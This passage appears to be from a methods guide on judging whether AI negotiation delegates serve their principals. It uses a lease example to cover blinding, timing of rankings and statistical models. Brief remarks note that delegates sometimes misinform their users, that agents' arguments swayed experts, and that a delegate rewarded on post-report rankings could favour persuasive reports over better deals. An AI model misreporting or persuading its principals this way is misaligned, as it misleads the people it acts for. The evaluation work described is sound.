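Removing the delegate's name from a lease does not hide the source if the tenant can work it out from other clues. The easiest clue to remove is writing style. A language model might describe deal A as "a pet-friendly 12-month home at a competitive $1,950", while the landlord's own draft would say "Rent $1,950 pcm. 1 dog permitted." Prices can also reveal the source. If the delegate usually makes counter-offers such as $1,947 and the evaluator writes alternatives in round numbers, the odd figure stands out. Rewording the leases doesn't fix this, because the evaluator can't round the delegate's rent without changing the deal. It is better to write the rents in the alternatives to the same precision.

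Unequal detail is harder to avoid, because the signed lease is a complete contract and an alternative may exist only as three terms in a log. A tenant who sees one lease with a move-in date, a deposit and a rule about bicycles in the hallway, next to three leases with none of these, will correctly guess which one the delegate signed. People may also fill the gaps with assumptions. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, language models relied less on the source when given the missing information. If a re-run left a term open, the evaluator can copy it in full from the landlord's standard contract. If the landlord has no standard contract, the evaluator can ask him for the term, or leave it out of every lease if it would be the same in all of them.

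Transcripts reveal which deal is the delegate's. Project Deal's participants could watch two of the four markets on Slack, and a tenant might see the delegate's messages in a shared inbox or receive a notification when the landlord accepts. The evaluator can ask the delegate's operator to turn off notifications and close the channel during the test. If the tenant has already seen some of the negotiation, the evaluator should record what they saw and analyse their answers separately. The timing of the test also matters, because a delegate that has already signed has often told its principal the terms.

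The most awkward clue is a term that follows an instruction only the delegate received. Suppose the tenant messaged the delegate halfway through the negotiation to ask for a parking space. Deal A includes one, but the other leases don't, because the evaluator wrote them from the original briefing. The tenant will recognise A immediately and have a good reason to prefer it, so the comparison is unfair as well as unblinded. The evaluator can avoid this by giving the later instruction to every re-run and following it in every lease written by hand.

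Sometimes the delegate gets the parking space and a re-run with the same instruction does not. The parking space is then a real advantage of the delegate's deal, and removing it from the table to keep the comparison blind would hide the difference the tenant should be judging. The evaluator should leave it in, accept that some tenants will guess which deal is the delegate's, and say so when reporting the results.

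### Preparing the comparison

The evaluator can deal with most of these clues by separating the people who know the source from the people who talk to the tenant or handle the answers. For the lease, the procedure might go like this:

1. Someone with no connection to the delegate lists the terms to compare, such as rent, deposit, start date, length, pets, fee for leaving early, repairs and bills. Ideally they do this before seeing any of the deals. If one lease turns out to contain an important term that is not on the list, they add a line for it to every lease.
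2. A third party copies the terms of each lease into the same form, working from documents without names or logos. A second person does the same independently, and the two settle any difference by going back to the contract. A language model could do the copying, but a person should check it, since a dropped exit fee would change the ranking.
3. A computer gives each lease a neutral code, shuffles the order for each tenant and keeps the key that links codes to sources. Codes such as K, P, R and T are better than A to D, which look like a ranking.
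4. The administrator, who explains the task to the tenant, sees only the codes and answers questions from a script. Someone who knew which lease was the delegate's could give it away by a pause or by reading one lease more warmly than the others.
5. The analyst decides how to treat ties, incomplete answers and tenants who failed the attention check while the leases still carry their codes. Only then does the analyst open the key and calculate the win rate.

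Shuffling matters even when the leases have the same format. Wu cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. No one gave position as a reason, and people described differences in quality that did not exist. If the delegate's lease were always on the right, it could win many comparisons just because of its position. Four leases can appear in 24 different orders, so with 40 tenants the evaluator can't use each order equally often, but can put every lease in every position ten times.

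Wu's experiment is a useful model for the later steps. The server held the plan for which pages to swap and never sent it to the participant's browser, so participants could not find it in the page's code. Raters then sorted the participants' explanations, which they received in random order and without the labels showing whether each participant had caught the swap. Most of the raters were language models, and Wu checked their classifications by hand. An evaluator who asks tenants to explain their rankings can likewise shuffle the explanations and remove any mention of the delegate before someone sorts them.

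### Checking whether the blind worked

The simplest check on the blinding is to ask each tenant which lease they think the delegate made. The best time to ask is after the ranking and before the reveal, because asking earlier would prompt the tenant to look for the delegate's lease.

With four leases, a tenant guessing at random will be right 25% of the time, so 40 tenants should produce about ten correct guesses. Suppose 14 guess correctly, which is 35%. Random guessing would produce 14 or more about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence of a leak. The evaluator would need at least 16 correct guesses to bring that chance below 5%. But 14 correct guesses do not show that the blind worked either. With so few tenants, the true rate could plausibly lie between 22% and 50%. A rate of 50% would mean that a third of the tenants recognised the lease and the rest guessed, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.25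 = 0.50. With 200 tenants, 70 or more correct guesses (the same 35%) would happen by luck only about once in a thousand tests.

Correct guesses can also be common without a leak. Many people assume that their own delegate did well, so they guess that the lease they like best is the delegate's. If lease A is the delegate's, 14 of the 40 tenants rank it first, and everyone guesses their favourite, then 14 will be right even though nothing in the table identified the source. Drug trials have the same problem, because patients who feel better tend to guess that they received the drug.

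For that reason, excluding the tenants who guessed correctly is a mistake. In this example, the exclusion alone would cut the delegate's win rate from 35% to zero, because it would remove all 14 tenants who ranked A first and leave the 26 who preferred something else.

#### Bang's blinding index

Bang, Ni and Davis proposed a more informative measure in 2004 for clinical trials that compare two treatments. For each treatment group, it is the number of people who guessed their treatment correctly minus the number who guessed wrongly, divided by the total number in the group, including those who said they didn't know. A value of 1 means that everyone guessed correctly, 0 is what random guessing would give, and −1 means that everyone guessed wrongly.

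The index suits a test in which each tenant judges a single lease. For example, 80 tenants might each see one lease, with a random draw giving 40 of them the delegate's and 40 an alternative. The evaluator tells them that the two are equally likely and asks whether theirs came from the delegate. Asking this about each lease in a set of four, one of them the delegate's, would distort the index, because a tenant who always answered "not the delegate's" would be right three times out of four.

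If 22 of those who saw the delegate's lease say yes, 8 say no and 10 don't know, the index for that group is (22 − 8)/40 = 0.35. Interpreting it requires the other group's index. If 21 of those who saw the alternative correctly say no, 9 say yes and 10 don't know, their index is 0.30, and tenants in both groups seem able to tell which lease they saw. If 20 of them say yes, 10 say no and 10 don't know, their index is −0.25. Tenants in both groups are then inclined to say "the delegate's", which is optimism and not evidence of a leak.

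Guessing by preference can still produce two positive values. In the next example, tenants have no clue to the source of the lease they saw. 80% of those who would sign it say it was the delegate's, as do 20% of those who would not. More people would sign the delegate's lease because it is better.

| | Saw the delegate's lease | Saw the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Would sign | 30 people, of whom 24 say "the delegate's" | 15 people, of whom 12 say "the delegate's" |
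| Would not sign | 10 people, of whom 2 say "the delegate's" | 25 people, of whom 5 say "the delegate's" |
| All | 26 of 40 say "the delegate's" | 17 of 40 say "the delegate's" |
| Bang's index | (26 − 14)/40 = 0.30 | (23 − 17)/40 = 0.15 |

The first two rows show no leak, although both values are positive, as they would be with one. Among tenants who would sign, 80% say "the delegate's" whichever lease they saw, and among those who would not, 20% do. With a leak, tenants who saw the delegate's lease would say "the delegate's" more often than equally satisfied tenants who saw the alternative. An evaluator should therefore compare guesses among people who liked their lease about equally. "Would sign" is a crude measure of liking, so a small difference within a row could mean that people who saw the better lease liked it more. Ratings from 1 to 7 would allow a finer comparison.

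The evaluator can also ask tenants why they guessed as they did. An answer like "It was the only one that mentioned Biscuit" identifies a leak that the evaluator can fix before the next session, while "it was the best one" suggests that the tenant guessed by preference. Wu's participants gave confident reasons for choices they had never made, so these answers are better for finding possible leaks than for ruling them out.

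### Ranking again after reading the report

Withholding the report may deprive the principal of facts needed to compare the deals. The landlord might have told the delegate that he plans to sell the building in the autumn, which would change how the tenant judges a 6-month lease. Or the delegate might have settled at $1,950 without pushing for $1,920 because another applicant was coming to see the flat that evening. A tenant who ranks D above A without knowing about the other applicant is blaming the delegate for not taking a risk that the tenant might also have refused.

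The planned sale affects every lease, so the evaluator can include it in the table from the start without revealing which lease is the delegate's. The information about the rival applicant explains only the delegate's decision, so including it would identify A as the delegate's lease. The tenant therefore ranks the leases blind, reads the delegate's report, and ranks them again, and the evaluator measures how far the delegate's lease has moved in the ranking.

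The analyst study also asked specialists for their view before the agent argued its case. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, specialists who had already stated a preference changed it 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. Stating a preference first did not protect them from the agent's influence, but it made the influence visible. Mediafax also reports that one proposed remedy was to ask for the expert's opinion before the agent makes its recommendation.

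A change in the second ranking may not be due to the report, because people also change their answers when nothing has happened. Roughly one choice in seven in the six-packs study reflected this kind of inconsistency. The evaluator therefore needs a group of tenants who rank twice without reading anything in between. A third group can help separate the effect of the report's facts from the effect of its salesmanship. These tenants read only the facts, written in plain sentences and checked against the negotiation messages, because delegates sometimes misinform their own users.

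With invented figures for three groups of 60 tenants, the results might look like this:

| What tenants read between the rankings | A ranked first, blind | A ranked first, second time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 22 |
| The checked facts | 20 | 27 |
| The delegate's full report | 20 | 33 |

A net 13 tenants moved to A after reading the full report, but two would probably have moved anyway. The checked facts account for about five more, and the remaining six must have responded to something else in the report, such as its arguments, its tone or any claims that failed the check. Tenants in both reading groups could work out which lease was the delegate's, so knowing the source probably accounts for some of the five. An evaluator could measure that effect separately by adding a group that learns only which lease was the delegate's. With groups of 60, a difference of five tenants could easily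 be luck, so a real test would need several hundred tenants in each group.

The second ranking may understate the report's effect, because some people will repeat their first answer to seem consistent. It can also overstate how much a report would persuade a tenant in ordinary use, where it arrives with one signed lease and nothing to compare it with. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* found that when participants moved from reading advice to choosing an adviser for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards advisers that recommended the decisions matching their values. This is another reason to be careful about reactions to reading, since a tenant may like a report's reasoning but not want the lease.

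The evaluator should decide in advance which ranking will count as endorsement. If there is time to collect it, the best choice is the ranking the principal makes after seeing the checked facts, since a considered judgement needs the relevant facts but not the delegate's praise of its own work. If only two rankings are possible, the blind one should count, and the evaluator should list beside it the ranking made after the principal reads the delegate's report. Rewarding a delegate for that later ranking would also encourage it to write better reports instead of making better deals.

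## When to ask

A tenant may rank the same leases differently on different days, because over time they learn more and gain more reason to like one of them. An evaluator has five natural moments to ask for a ranking.

| When the evaluator asks | What the principal knows | What can distort the answer | Does the blind survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the negotiation, about hypothetical deals | Their own wishes | Poor guesses about how much each term will matter | Yes, because the delegate has no deal yet |
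| Before signing, with real terms on the table | Every term of every deal | A deadline, or messages from the delegate | Yes, if the evaluator holds back the delegate's report |
| After signing, when the principal doesn't know which deal binds them | Every term, and that one of the deals is theirs | Guesses about which deal it is, and the loss of the no-deal option | Yes, but a wrong guess can do as much harm as a leak |
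| After the reveal | Which deal is theirs and that the delegate made it | Commitment to that deal, and opinions about AI | No |
| After living with the deal | How one of the deals turned out | Experience of one deal only, and events nobody could foresee | No |

### Before the negotiation

Before the delegate starts work, a tenant can rank only invented leases, because nobody knows yet what the landlord will accept. The ranking records what the tenant wanted before anyone could influence them, but it can't show whether they endorse the delegate's deal.

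The weakness is that the tenant has to predict how each lease would feel. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a research review, reports that people are generally very accurate at predicting whether an event will make them feel good or bad, but much less accurate at predicting how strongly. Sports fans overestimate how much a win or a loss will affect them. A tenant will know that keeping the dog is good and a high exit fee is bad. But choosing between A, the 12-month lease with the dog, and C, the 6-month one, depends on how much the shorter term is worth, which is harder to predict.

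*Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) gives two reasons why people overestimate how strongly and how long they will react to events. They forget that other events will occupy their thoughts, and they don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of a disappointment and recover from it. A tenant imagining a year without the dog may think only about missing it. The differences between hypothetical leases may therefore seem larger to the tenant than they would feel during the year.

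### Before anyone signs

The best time to ask whether the tenant endorses the deal is after the delegate and the landlord have agreed terms but before the tenant has accepted them. The tenant can then compare real leases and still refuse all of them. They have no decision to defend yet, and their ranking of the leases can affect what happens next.

A delegate normally closes the deal itself. If it has to wait for approval, it is closer to the Advisor in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, and it may hold out for longer, as the agents with a user did in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*. The evaluator can avoid this by leaving the delegate's instructions unchanged and intercepting its signature. The landlord has to agree to keep the offer open for a day or two, or the tenant may rush the ranking for fear of losing the flat. Pausing every deal isn't practical for a delegate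 that settles hundreds of refunds an hour, but the evaluator could pause a random sample.

### Bound by an unknown deal

The evaluator can also ask after the delegate has signed but before the reveal, as Anthropic did in Project Deal. The delegate can then work normally, and the source of each deal stays hidden. But the principal can no longer refuse the signed deal, which gives them a reason to like it, though they don't know which one it is.

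Some principals will guess which deal is their delegate's, and cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs, may then affect how much they like it. *When dissonance is reduced* (1975) studied people who had complied with a request that could have unwanted consequences. Those who believed they would get no more information about the consequences changed their attitudes immediately if they thought unwanted consequences were certain or possible. A tenant who expects a reveal may wait for it instead. But the study also found that attitudes did not change back when the expected consequences failed to occur. A tenant who decides that lease K must be theirs and warms to it may therefore go on liking K after learning that they have lease P. Applying the study to leases is an inference, but it is another reason to ask tenants to guess which lease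 is the delegate's.

Signing may also change the tenant's view of the no-deal option more than their ranking of the leases. They can no longer stay in the old flat, so they have a reason to think less of it. They could come to prefer all four leases to the no-deal option without ranking the leases any differently. An evaluator who asks after the tenant signs should therefore trust answers to "Would you sign this?" less than the ranking.

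### After the reveal

A well-known racetrack study offers evidence that commitment changes judgement. In 1968 Knox and Inkster asked people how confident they were in their horse, either just before or just after they bet. *More On Cognitive Dissonance and Markets* (DePalma, 2007) quotes the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who describes bettors as much more confident just after betting than just before, although nothing about the horse had changed.

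The comparison has a possible flaw because different people answered before and after betting. Someone who is unsure while queuing may walk away, which would leave more confident people among those who have bet. Bettors might also pick up information at the last moment, such as a change in the odds. In *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977) addressed the second problem by interviewing visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition just before or just after they agreed to play a game of chance, about which there was nothing useful to learn. The result strongly supported Knox and Inkster.

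*Importance of Decision and Postdecision Dissonance* (Stevick, Martin and Showalter, 1991) repeated the racetrack study with 129 bettors in Charleston, West Virginia. It found the rise in confidence again, but no significant relationship between confidence and the size of the bet, although dissonance theory predicts a stronger effect when more is at stake. Small deals may therefore raise a principal's confidence too. But the study only compared bets above and below $5, so it is weak evidence about deals as large as a year's rent.

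Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested what happens when people can undo a choice. They taught Harvard students to print two of their own photographs and then asked them to give one up. Some students could swap the prints over the next few days, while the others' choice was final. Before choosing, and again about three and eleven days later, the students rated how much they preferred one print to the other.

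Students who couldn't swap grew fonder of the print they had kept than students who could. Only one student asked to swap. The difference was still there on day eleven, after the chance to swap had passed, but was only marginally significant by then. Another group of students, who predicted their feelings, expected the chance to swap to make no difference. The main comparison rested on only about 25 students, and those who knew their choice was final might have chosen more carefully.

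A second experiment ruled out more careful choosing as the explanation. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and chose between their third and fourth choices. The experimenter told them only afterward whether they could exchange the poster during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, students who had to keep their poster ranked it an average of 0.71 places higher than before, while the ranking hardly changed among those who could exchange it. Another 89 students were given a description of both versions, and 66% said they would rather take part in the one that allowed exchanges.

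Gilbert and Ebert suggest that people look for faults in a choice while they can still change their minds, and start looking for virtues once they can't. The tenant's freedom to refuse is therefore useful to an evaluator who wants a critical judgement. The same effect makes rankings hard to compare across deals with different exit terms. A tenant with a 14-day right to cancel may judge a lease more harshly than a tenant without that right, even if the other terms are the same.

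These participants had chosen their own horses, prints and posters, whereas a delegate chooses for its principal, which may weaken the effect. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports a study in which people rated holiday destinations, chose between similar ones, and rated them again immediately and three years later. They liked the chosen destinations more both times, but only if they had chosen for themselves, not on a computer's instruction.

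There are still reasons to expect the reveal to have some effect. Gilbert and Ebert argue that owning something permanently tends to make people like it more, and mention contestants who see how valuable a prize is moments after winning it. Wu's participants defended responses they mistakenly believed they had picked. A tenant who wrote a careful briefing may feel that the resulting lease was their own choice, while one who left everything to the delegate may not. If so, the reveal would raise the ranking of the delegate's deal most among the principals who were most involved.

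### Whether choosing changes what people like

Much of the research on commitment uses the free-choice experiment, which Brehm introduced in 1956. People rank a set of objects, choose between two they ranked close together, and then rank the whole set again. The chosen object usually moves up and the rejected one moves down. Psychologists call the combined movement spread, and for decades they treated it as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more. Brehm expected the discomfort to be greatest when the options are nearly equal in appeal, as A and C are for the tenant.

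In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen showed that the method can find this shift even when nobody's preferences change. A ranking is an imperfect measure of what people like, and their choice gives more information about the same preferences. Researchers who sort people by their choice are partly sorting them by what they already liked, so the next ranking will tend to agree with the choice.

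Suppose 500 tenants have just ranked A above C. Of these, 400 really prefer A, and 100 prefer C but ranked the two carelessly. Their preferences never change, and whenever they answer, they give their true preference 80% of the time and the opposite 20%.

| | Truly prefer A | Truly prefer C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked A above C the first time | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Then chose A | 320 | 20 | 340 |
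| Chose A and ranked A above C again | 256 | 4 | 260 |

Another 500 tenants with the same mix of preferences rank the leases twice without choosing in between, and 340 of them (68%) put A above C the second time. Brehm's comparison leaves out tenants in the first group who chose C, since they contradicted their first ranking. Of the 340 who remain in that group, 260 (76%) put A above C again. The difference of eight percentage points arises because the exclusion removed 80 of the 100 tenants who had preferred C from the start, not because choosing A made it more popular.

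The solution is to ask the comparison group to choose as well, but after their second ranking, and leave out those who chose C. That group would also come out at 260 of 340, and the gap would disappear. Chen and Risen used this design with 80 students who ranked 15 art prints and chose between their seventh and ninth. The spread averaged 2.20 places among those who chose before their second ranking and 1.75 among those who chose after it, and the difference was not significant. The spread in the second group can't have been a reaction to a choice they had not yet made.

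In that experiment, students made twelve choices and received only one of the posters. Chen and Risen repeated it with 100 students who knew they would get the poster they chose. The spread was 1.94 places when the choice came between the rankings and 0.94 when it came afterwards (p = 0.06). About half of the apparent effect was therefore an artefact, and the other half could be real or due to chance.

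Selinger and Tapp (2018), in *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people who never change their minds and showed that the artefact can go in either direction. With 12 objects, the average spread was 0.70 places when people chose between the sixth and seventh. It was −1.03 when they chose between the first and last, because an object at the top can only fall and one at the bottom can only rise. Their simplest remedy is to choose one pair of objects in advance for everyone, which brings the expected spread to zero without a comparison group. An evaluator with one set of leases can do this by deciding beforehand to track A against C, instead of whichever two leases each tenant ranked close together. They add that people may also rank more consistently after choosing because they remember their choice or have thought harder about the two objects.

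Later work hasn't settled how large the real effect is. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found an error in Chen and Risen's mathematical proof, though the result holds in a particular case. They also note that spread has appeared in experiments where the flaw should be absent, such as those with blind choices. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined studies designed to avoid the artefact and concluded that choosing does change preferences. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* criticises related experiments and reports a new one that found no such change.

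Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, also found no effect, but tested a different kind of choice. They offered people in Britain a lottery alongside one that was plainly better or plainly worse, and played the choices for real money. This let them randomly determine whether people took or rejected the first lottery, without deceiving them. Both groups later chose it almost equally often over a third lottery. This suggests that an obvious choice, such as D over the otherwise identical but more expensive A, won't change a tenant's preferences. Choosing between A and C still might, because the tenant has to give something up either way.

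An evaluator who surveys only the people who accepted a deal can reproduce the free-choice artefact. Suppose 100 tenants rate the delegate's lease before signing, 30 refuse it, and the evaluator asks the other 70 to rate it again after the reveal. The 70 will probably rate it higher than the original 100 did, even if nobody changed their mind. Any comparison over time should include everyone who started or, failing that, use the earlier and later answers of the same people.

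### After living with the deal

After a month, the tenant has lived under lease A but has only read about B, C and D in a table. The tenant now associates A with a noisy boiler and a landlord who answers messages late, though both would have been the same under any of the four leases.

The distortion can also favour A. The tenant knows how A feels but must predict how the other deals would have felt, and people tend to exaggerate how strongly they would feel. Someone who has got used to paying $1,950 may hardly notice it, yet imagine that a year without the dog would be miserable. Part of A's lead would then come from comparing an experience with a prediction. Any effect of commitment may also persist, as it did in Gilbert and Ebert's study eleven days after the choice.

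Events can change the ranking for reasons unrelated to the delegate. If the tenant loses their job in the third week and has to move, the 6-month lease will look best. The delegate could not have known this, so the change is not evidence about how well it bargained. Other events reveal faults that were there from the start. If the landlord refuses to fix the boiler and the repairs clause turns out to be too vague to enforce, the delegate agreed to a weak clause. The evaluator should therefore ask what has happened since the tenant moved in, and separate bad luck from terms that a careful negotiator would have questioned.

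Asking people for their reasons can change how satisfied they are later. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, had people evaluate two types of poster and choose one to take home. Those who had to think about their reasons chose a different type from the others, and were less satisfied with it three weeks later. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who look for reasons concentrate on features that are easy to put into words. A tenant comparing leases might then pay more attention to the rent than to the light in the kitchen. The evaluator should ask for explanations only after the ranking is complete, and should ask either every tenant or none. Otherwise, a difference caused by the explanations could seem to come from the timing.

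If the landlord has agreed to honour the alternatives, the evaluator can also get some evidence of what living under them is like. The evaluator could randomly assign some tenants to lease C and compare their satisfaction with that of tenants under lease A. Each tenant would still experience only one lease, so this would compare outcomes between people instead of asking one person to compare four leases.

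### A trial with four arms

To measure how much timing matters, an evaluator could randomly divide 400 principals into four arms of 100 and ask each principal once. Everyone ranks four deals, one of them the delegate's. There is no arm before the negotiation, because the delegate has no deal to include at that point. With invented results, the trial might look like this:

| When the principals ranked the deals | Ranked the delegate's deal first |
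|---|---|
| Before signing | 30 of 100 |
| Bound, without knowing which deal | 33 of 100 |
| After the reveal | 48 of 100 |
| After a month | 41 of 100 |

The next table compares the arms. The range is the 95% confidence interval, which gives the differences that fit the data reasonably well.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before signing, then bound | +3 | −10 to +16 | 0.65 |
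| Bound, then after the reveal | +15 | +2 to +28 | 0.03 |
| After the reveal, then after a month | −7 | −21 to +7 | 0.32 |
| Before signing, then after a month | +11 | −2 to +24 | 0.10 |

The three-point gap measures the effect of being bound by an unknown deal. The gap could easily be due to chance, but the trial is too small to rule out a real effect. The evaluator would need about 3,800 principals in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point difference.

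The 15-point gap, which measures the effect of the reveal, would be significant if it were the only comparison. But the evaluator is comparing three pairs of neighbouring arms, and a common correction for this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which the 15-point gap doesn't meet. The evidence is stronger for the 18-point gap between the arm before signing and the arm after the reveal, which has a p-value of 0.009. That gap would count as significant if the evaluator named it as the main comparison before the trial.

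Even a real jump at the reveal could come from principals' opinion of AI, their commitment to the deal, or both, because they learn at the same moment which deal binds them and that the delegate made it. The evaluator could separate these causes by adding a fifth arm in which principals learn which deal is the delegate's before signing and can still refuse it. A rise before signing would suggest an effect of knowing the source, and any further rise after signing would suggest an effect of commitment.

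The seven-point fall after a month could reflect fading enthusiasm, bad experiences or better information, but it is also small enough to be due to chance, as is the 11-point gap between the first arm and the last. If some tenants had moved out during the month and the evaluator had counted only those who stayed, the 41 could be too high, because the least satisfied would be missing.

When the tenants are asked would matter a great deal to anyone judging this delegate. Even if all 100 tenants ranked the deals at random, 30 or more would put the delegate's first about one time in seven, so the blind ranking before signing does not show that its deals are better than the alternatives. An evaluator who asked only after the reveal would find that nearly half the tenants ranked its deal first, and might conclude that it was doing well.

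### A protocol

A practical schedule asks three times and uses each ranking for something different.

1. Before the negotiation, the principal ranks four or five hypothetical deals and the no-deal option. The evaluator seals the ranking and gives the delegate only its ordinary briefing. If the delegate saw the ranking, it could aim for the deal at the top, and the evaluator would lose an independent record of what the principal wanted. The deals should contain the same trade-offs as the real ones are likely to, such as a dog against a shorter lease, but with different prices, so that the principal can't simply repeat the answers from memory later.
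2. After the delegate has agreed terms but before it signs, the principal ranks the real deals blind, again with the no-deal option. This is the main result, together with the second ranking that the principal makes after reading the checked facts. If the delegate has to sign at once, the evaluator can ask while the principal is bound but doesn't know which deal is theirs, and should say so when reporting the result.
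3. A month or more after the reveal, the principal ranks the same deals again and describes what has happened since. The evaluator reports this beside the blind ranking, along with the number of principals who dropped out, and does not let it replace the blind one.

The sealed ranking helps explain a poor result in the blind ranking. Suppose a tenant valued keeping the dog above a short lease before the negotiation and still does, but ranks the delegate's 12-month lease with the dog below another deal. The delegate probably understood the tenant's priorities but gave up too much to keep the dog. If the tenant now prefers the short lease, their priorities may have changed after they saw real terms, and the delegate could not have followed a preference the tenant didn't have when briefing it. Some answers will also change for no reason, so one tenant's reversal is weak evidence for either explanation.

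## Turning rankings into evidence

The evaluator has to work out how much of the pattern in the rankings reflects what principals prefer and how much comes from luck, careless answers or the choice of alternatives. The simplest summary of the rankings is the win rate.

### Win rates from small samples

In Project Deal, 17 of 28 people (61%) preferred their Opus bundle, and Anthropic reported a p-value of 0.345. The 95% confidence interval is more informative because it runs from about 42% to 76%, so the result is consistent with people not caring which model they have and also with three in four preferring Opus.

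With 28 pairs, at least 20 people would have had to agree for the result to be significant. If 60% of people in general preferred the Opus bundle, an experiment of this size would reach 20 only about 15% of the time. The table shows how many pairs an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of a significant result.

| True share who prefer the delegate's deal | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
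| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

Project Deal's design also reduced the number of pairs, because only about half the participants had both models. At that rate, 194 pairs would have required about 390 people to complete the ranking. If Anthropic had assigned models at random in run B and given everyone the other model in run C, all 61 people who ranked their bundles would have supplied a pair.

### What rate to expect by chance

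With more than two deals, an evaluator can compute two win rates. Suppose each of 40 tenants ranks four leases, and the delegate's lease comes first for 18 of them, second for 10, third for 8 and last for 4. Its first-place rate is 45%. A lease in first place beats three others, one in second place beats two, and so on, so the delegate's lease wins 82 of its 120 pairings, a pairwise rate of 68%. If the tenants ranked at random, these rates would be 25% and 50%. Without those benchmarks, the same delegate can look mediocre at 45% or very good at 68%. The first-place rate is closer to the decision a tenant makes, and the pairwise rate uses more of each tenant's ranking.

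Whether 25% is the right benchmark for 18 out of 40 depends on where the alternatives came from. If each tenant had their own negotiation, and the other three leases are re-runs by the same delegate under the same conditions, the original deal is one of four draws from the same source. With k deals, it should then rank first for one tenant in k on average, whatever the tenants like and however carelessly they answer. For four deals and 40 tenants, that is 10 first places, and 18 or more would occur by chance only about once in 200 tries.

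Such a result can't mean the delegate is good, because the same delegate negotiated all four leases. The tenants may have recognised the original, or the original may have had an advantage that the re-runs lacked, such as a tenant who answered the delegate's questions. The evaluator may also have selected the cases, for example by testing only deals the delegate's operator put forward. If the original instead ranks first much less often than 10 times, the landlord in the re-runs was probably easier to persuade than the real one. A comparison with re-runs is therefore a good way to test the procedure before using it to judge anyone.

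The 1/k benchmark doesn't apply if all 40 tenants rank the same four leases. There is a one in four chance that the original happened to be the best of the four, and then most tenants would put it first even without a leak. To use the benchmark, the evaluator needs many negotiations, each with its own re-runs.

If the alternatives come from somewhere else, such as another model, a human negotiator or the evaluator's own trade-offs, there is no particular rate to expect. The 45% then describes how the delegate's deals compare with this set, and different alternatives could have produced almost any figure. Careful tenants would never rank A first with D among the leases, but they might do so nearly every time if the evaluator replaced D with a third unattractive lease. Two delegates' win rates are therefore comparable only if the evaluator chose both sets of alternatives by the same rule.

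### Models that use the whole ranking

Simple win rates are hard to compare when tenants have seen different sets of leases. If an evaluator has a dozen leases and shows each tenant four, some leases will face stronger competition than others. Statistical models of choice correct for this by estimating how attractive each lease is on a common scale.

The Bradley-Terry model is the best-known model for choices between two options. It gives each option a positive number, its worth, and the chance that someone picks A over C is A's worth divided by the sum of A's and C's worths. If A has a worth of 0.4 and C has 0.3, the chance that a tenant picks A is 0.4/0.7, or about 57%. The evaluator, usually with a computer program, finds the worths that make the observed choices most probable.

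These predictions depend only on the ratios between worths, so the model can't show whether any option is good. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that two people can give identical preferences although one likes every option and the other dislikes them all. Including the no-deal option avoids this problem, because tenants would usually rather sign than refuse any lease with a higher worth than no deal.

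An evaluator can't put the results of two studies on one scale unless at least one option appears in both. The no-deal option could provide this link, but only if it means much the same thing in each study. It wouldn't if no deal meant staying in a pleasant flat at $1,900 in one study and having to leave within a fortnight in the other.

#### From pairs to full rankings

The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea to rankings. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling rankings in R*, describe a ranking as a series of choices. The tenant picks a favourite from all the options, then a favourite from those left, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking an option is its worth divided by the total worth of the options still available.

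Suppose the worths are 0.4 for A, 0.3 for C, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for the no-deal option. The chance that a tenant ranks them in exactly that order is

0.4/1.0 × 0.3/0.6 × 0.2/0.3 = 0.13.

This is the most likely of the 24 possible rankings, yet only about one tenant in eight gives it. Rankings can therefore vary widely even when there is a clear order of preference, so the evaluator shouldn't read much into one tenant's list.

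The model assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available (Luce's axiom). The attraction and compromise effects both violate this assumption. Near-copies cause a simpler problem, and re-runs often produce them, since the same delegate may settle within a few dollars of A several times. If the evaluator adds a copy of A to the four options above, the model gives the copy a worth of 0.4 too and predicts that 57% of tenants will choose one of the two, but the copies would probably share the 40% who wanted A. An evaluator with several nearly identical leases should show only one of them, chosen by a rule set beforehand.

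Another difficulty arises when an option always wins or always loses, because no finite worth then fits the data best. This happens with an attention-check lease that nobody prefers to anything, and may happen with the no-deal option if every lease is attractive. To handle it, Turner and colleagues' software adds a few invented comparisons with an imaginary extra option, in which each real option wins as often as it loses. This pulls all the worths towards each other. The effect is small with hundreds of rankings but can be large with five, as it was in their toy example. An evaluator with few tenants should report plain counts beside the model's estimates.

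How to analyse an incomplete ranking also depends on why it is incomplete. If a tenant sees four leases and picks only a favourite, the choice implies that the other three are worse. But if the evaluator showed the tenant only three of the leases, the ranking implies nothing about the fourth. Turner and colleagues note that the two cases have different formulas and that most programs can handle only one of them.

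### What a term is worth in rent

An evaluator who knows that tenants prefer A to B still doesn't know how much the dog matters. To find out, the evaluator can replace the separate worth of each lease with a score built from its terms, an approach that Cattelan traces to Springall (1973). The chance that a tenant prefers one lease then depends on the difference between the two scores.

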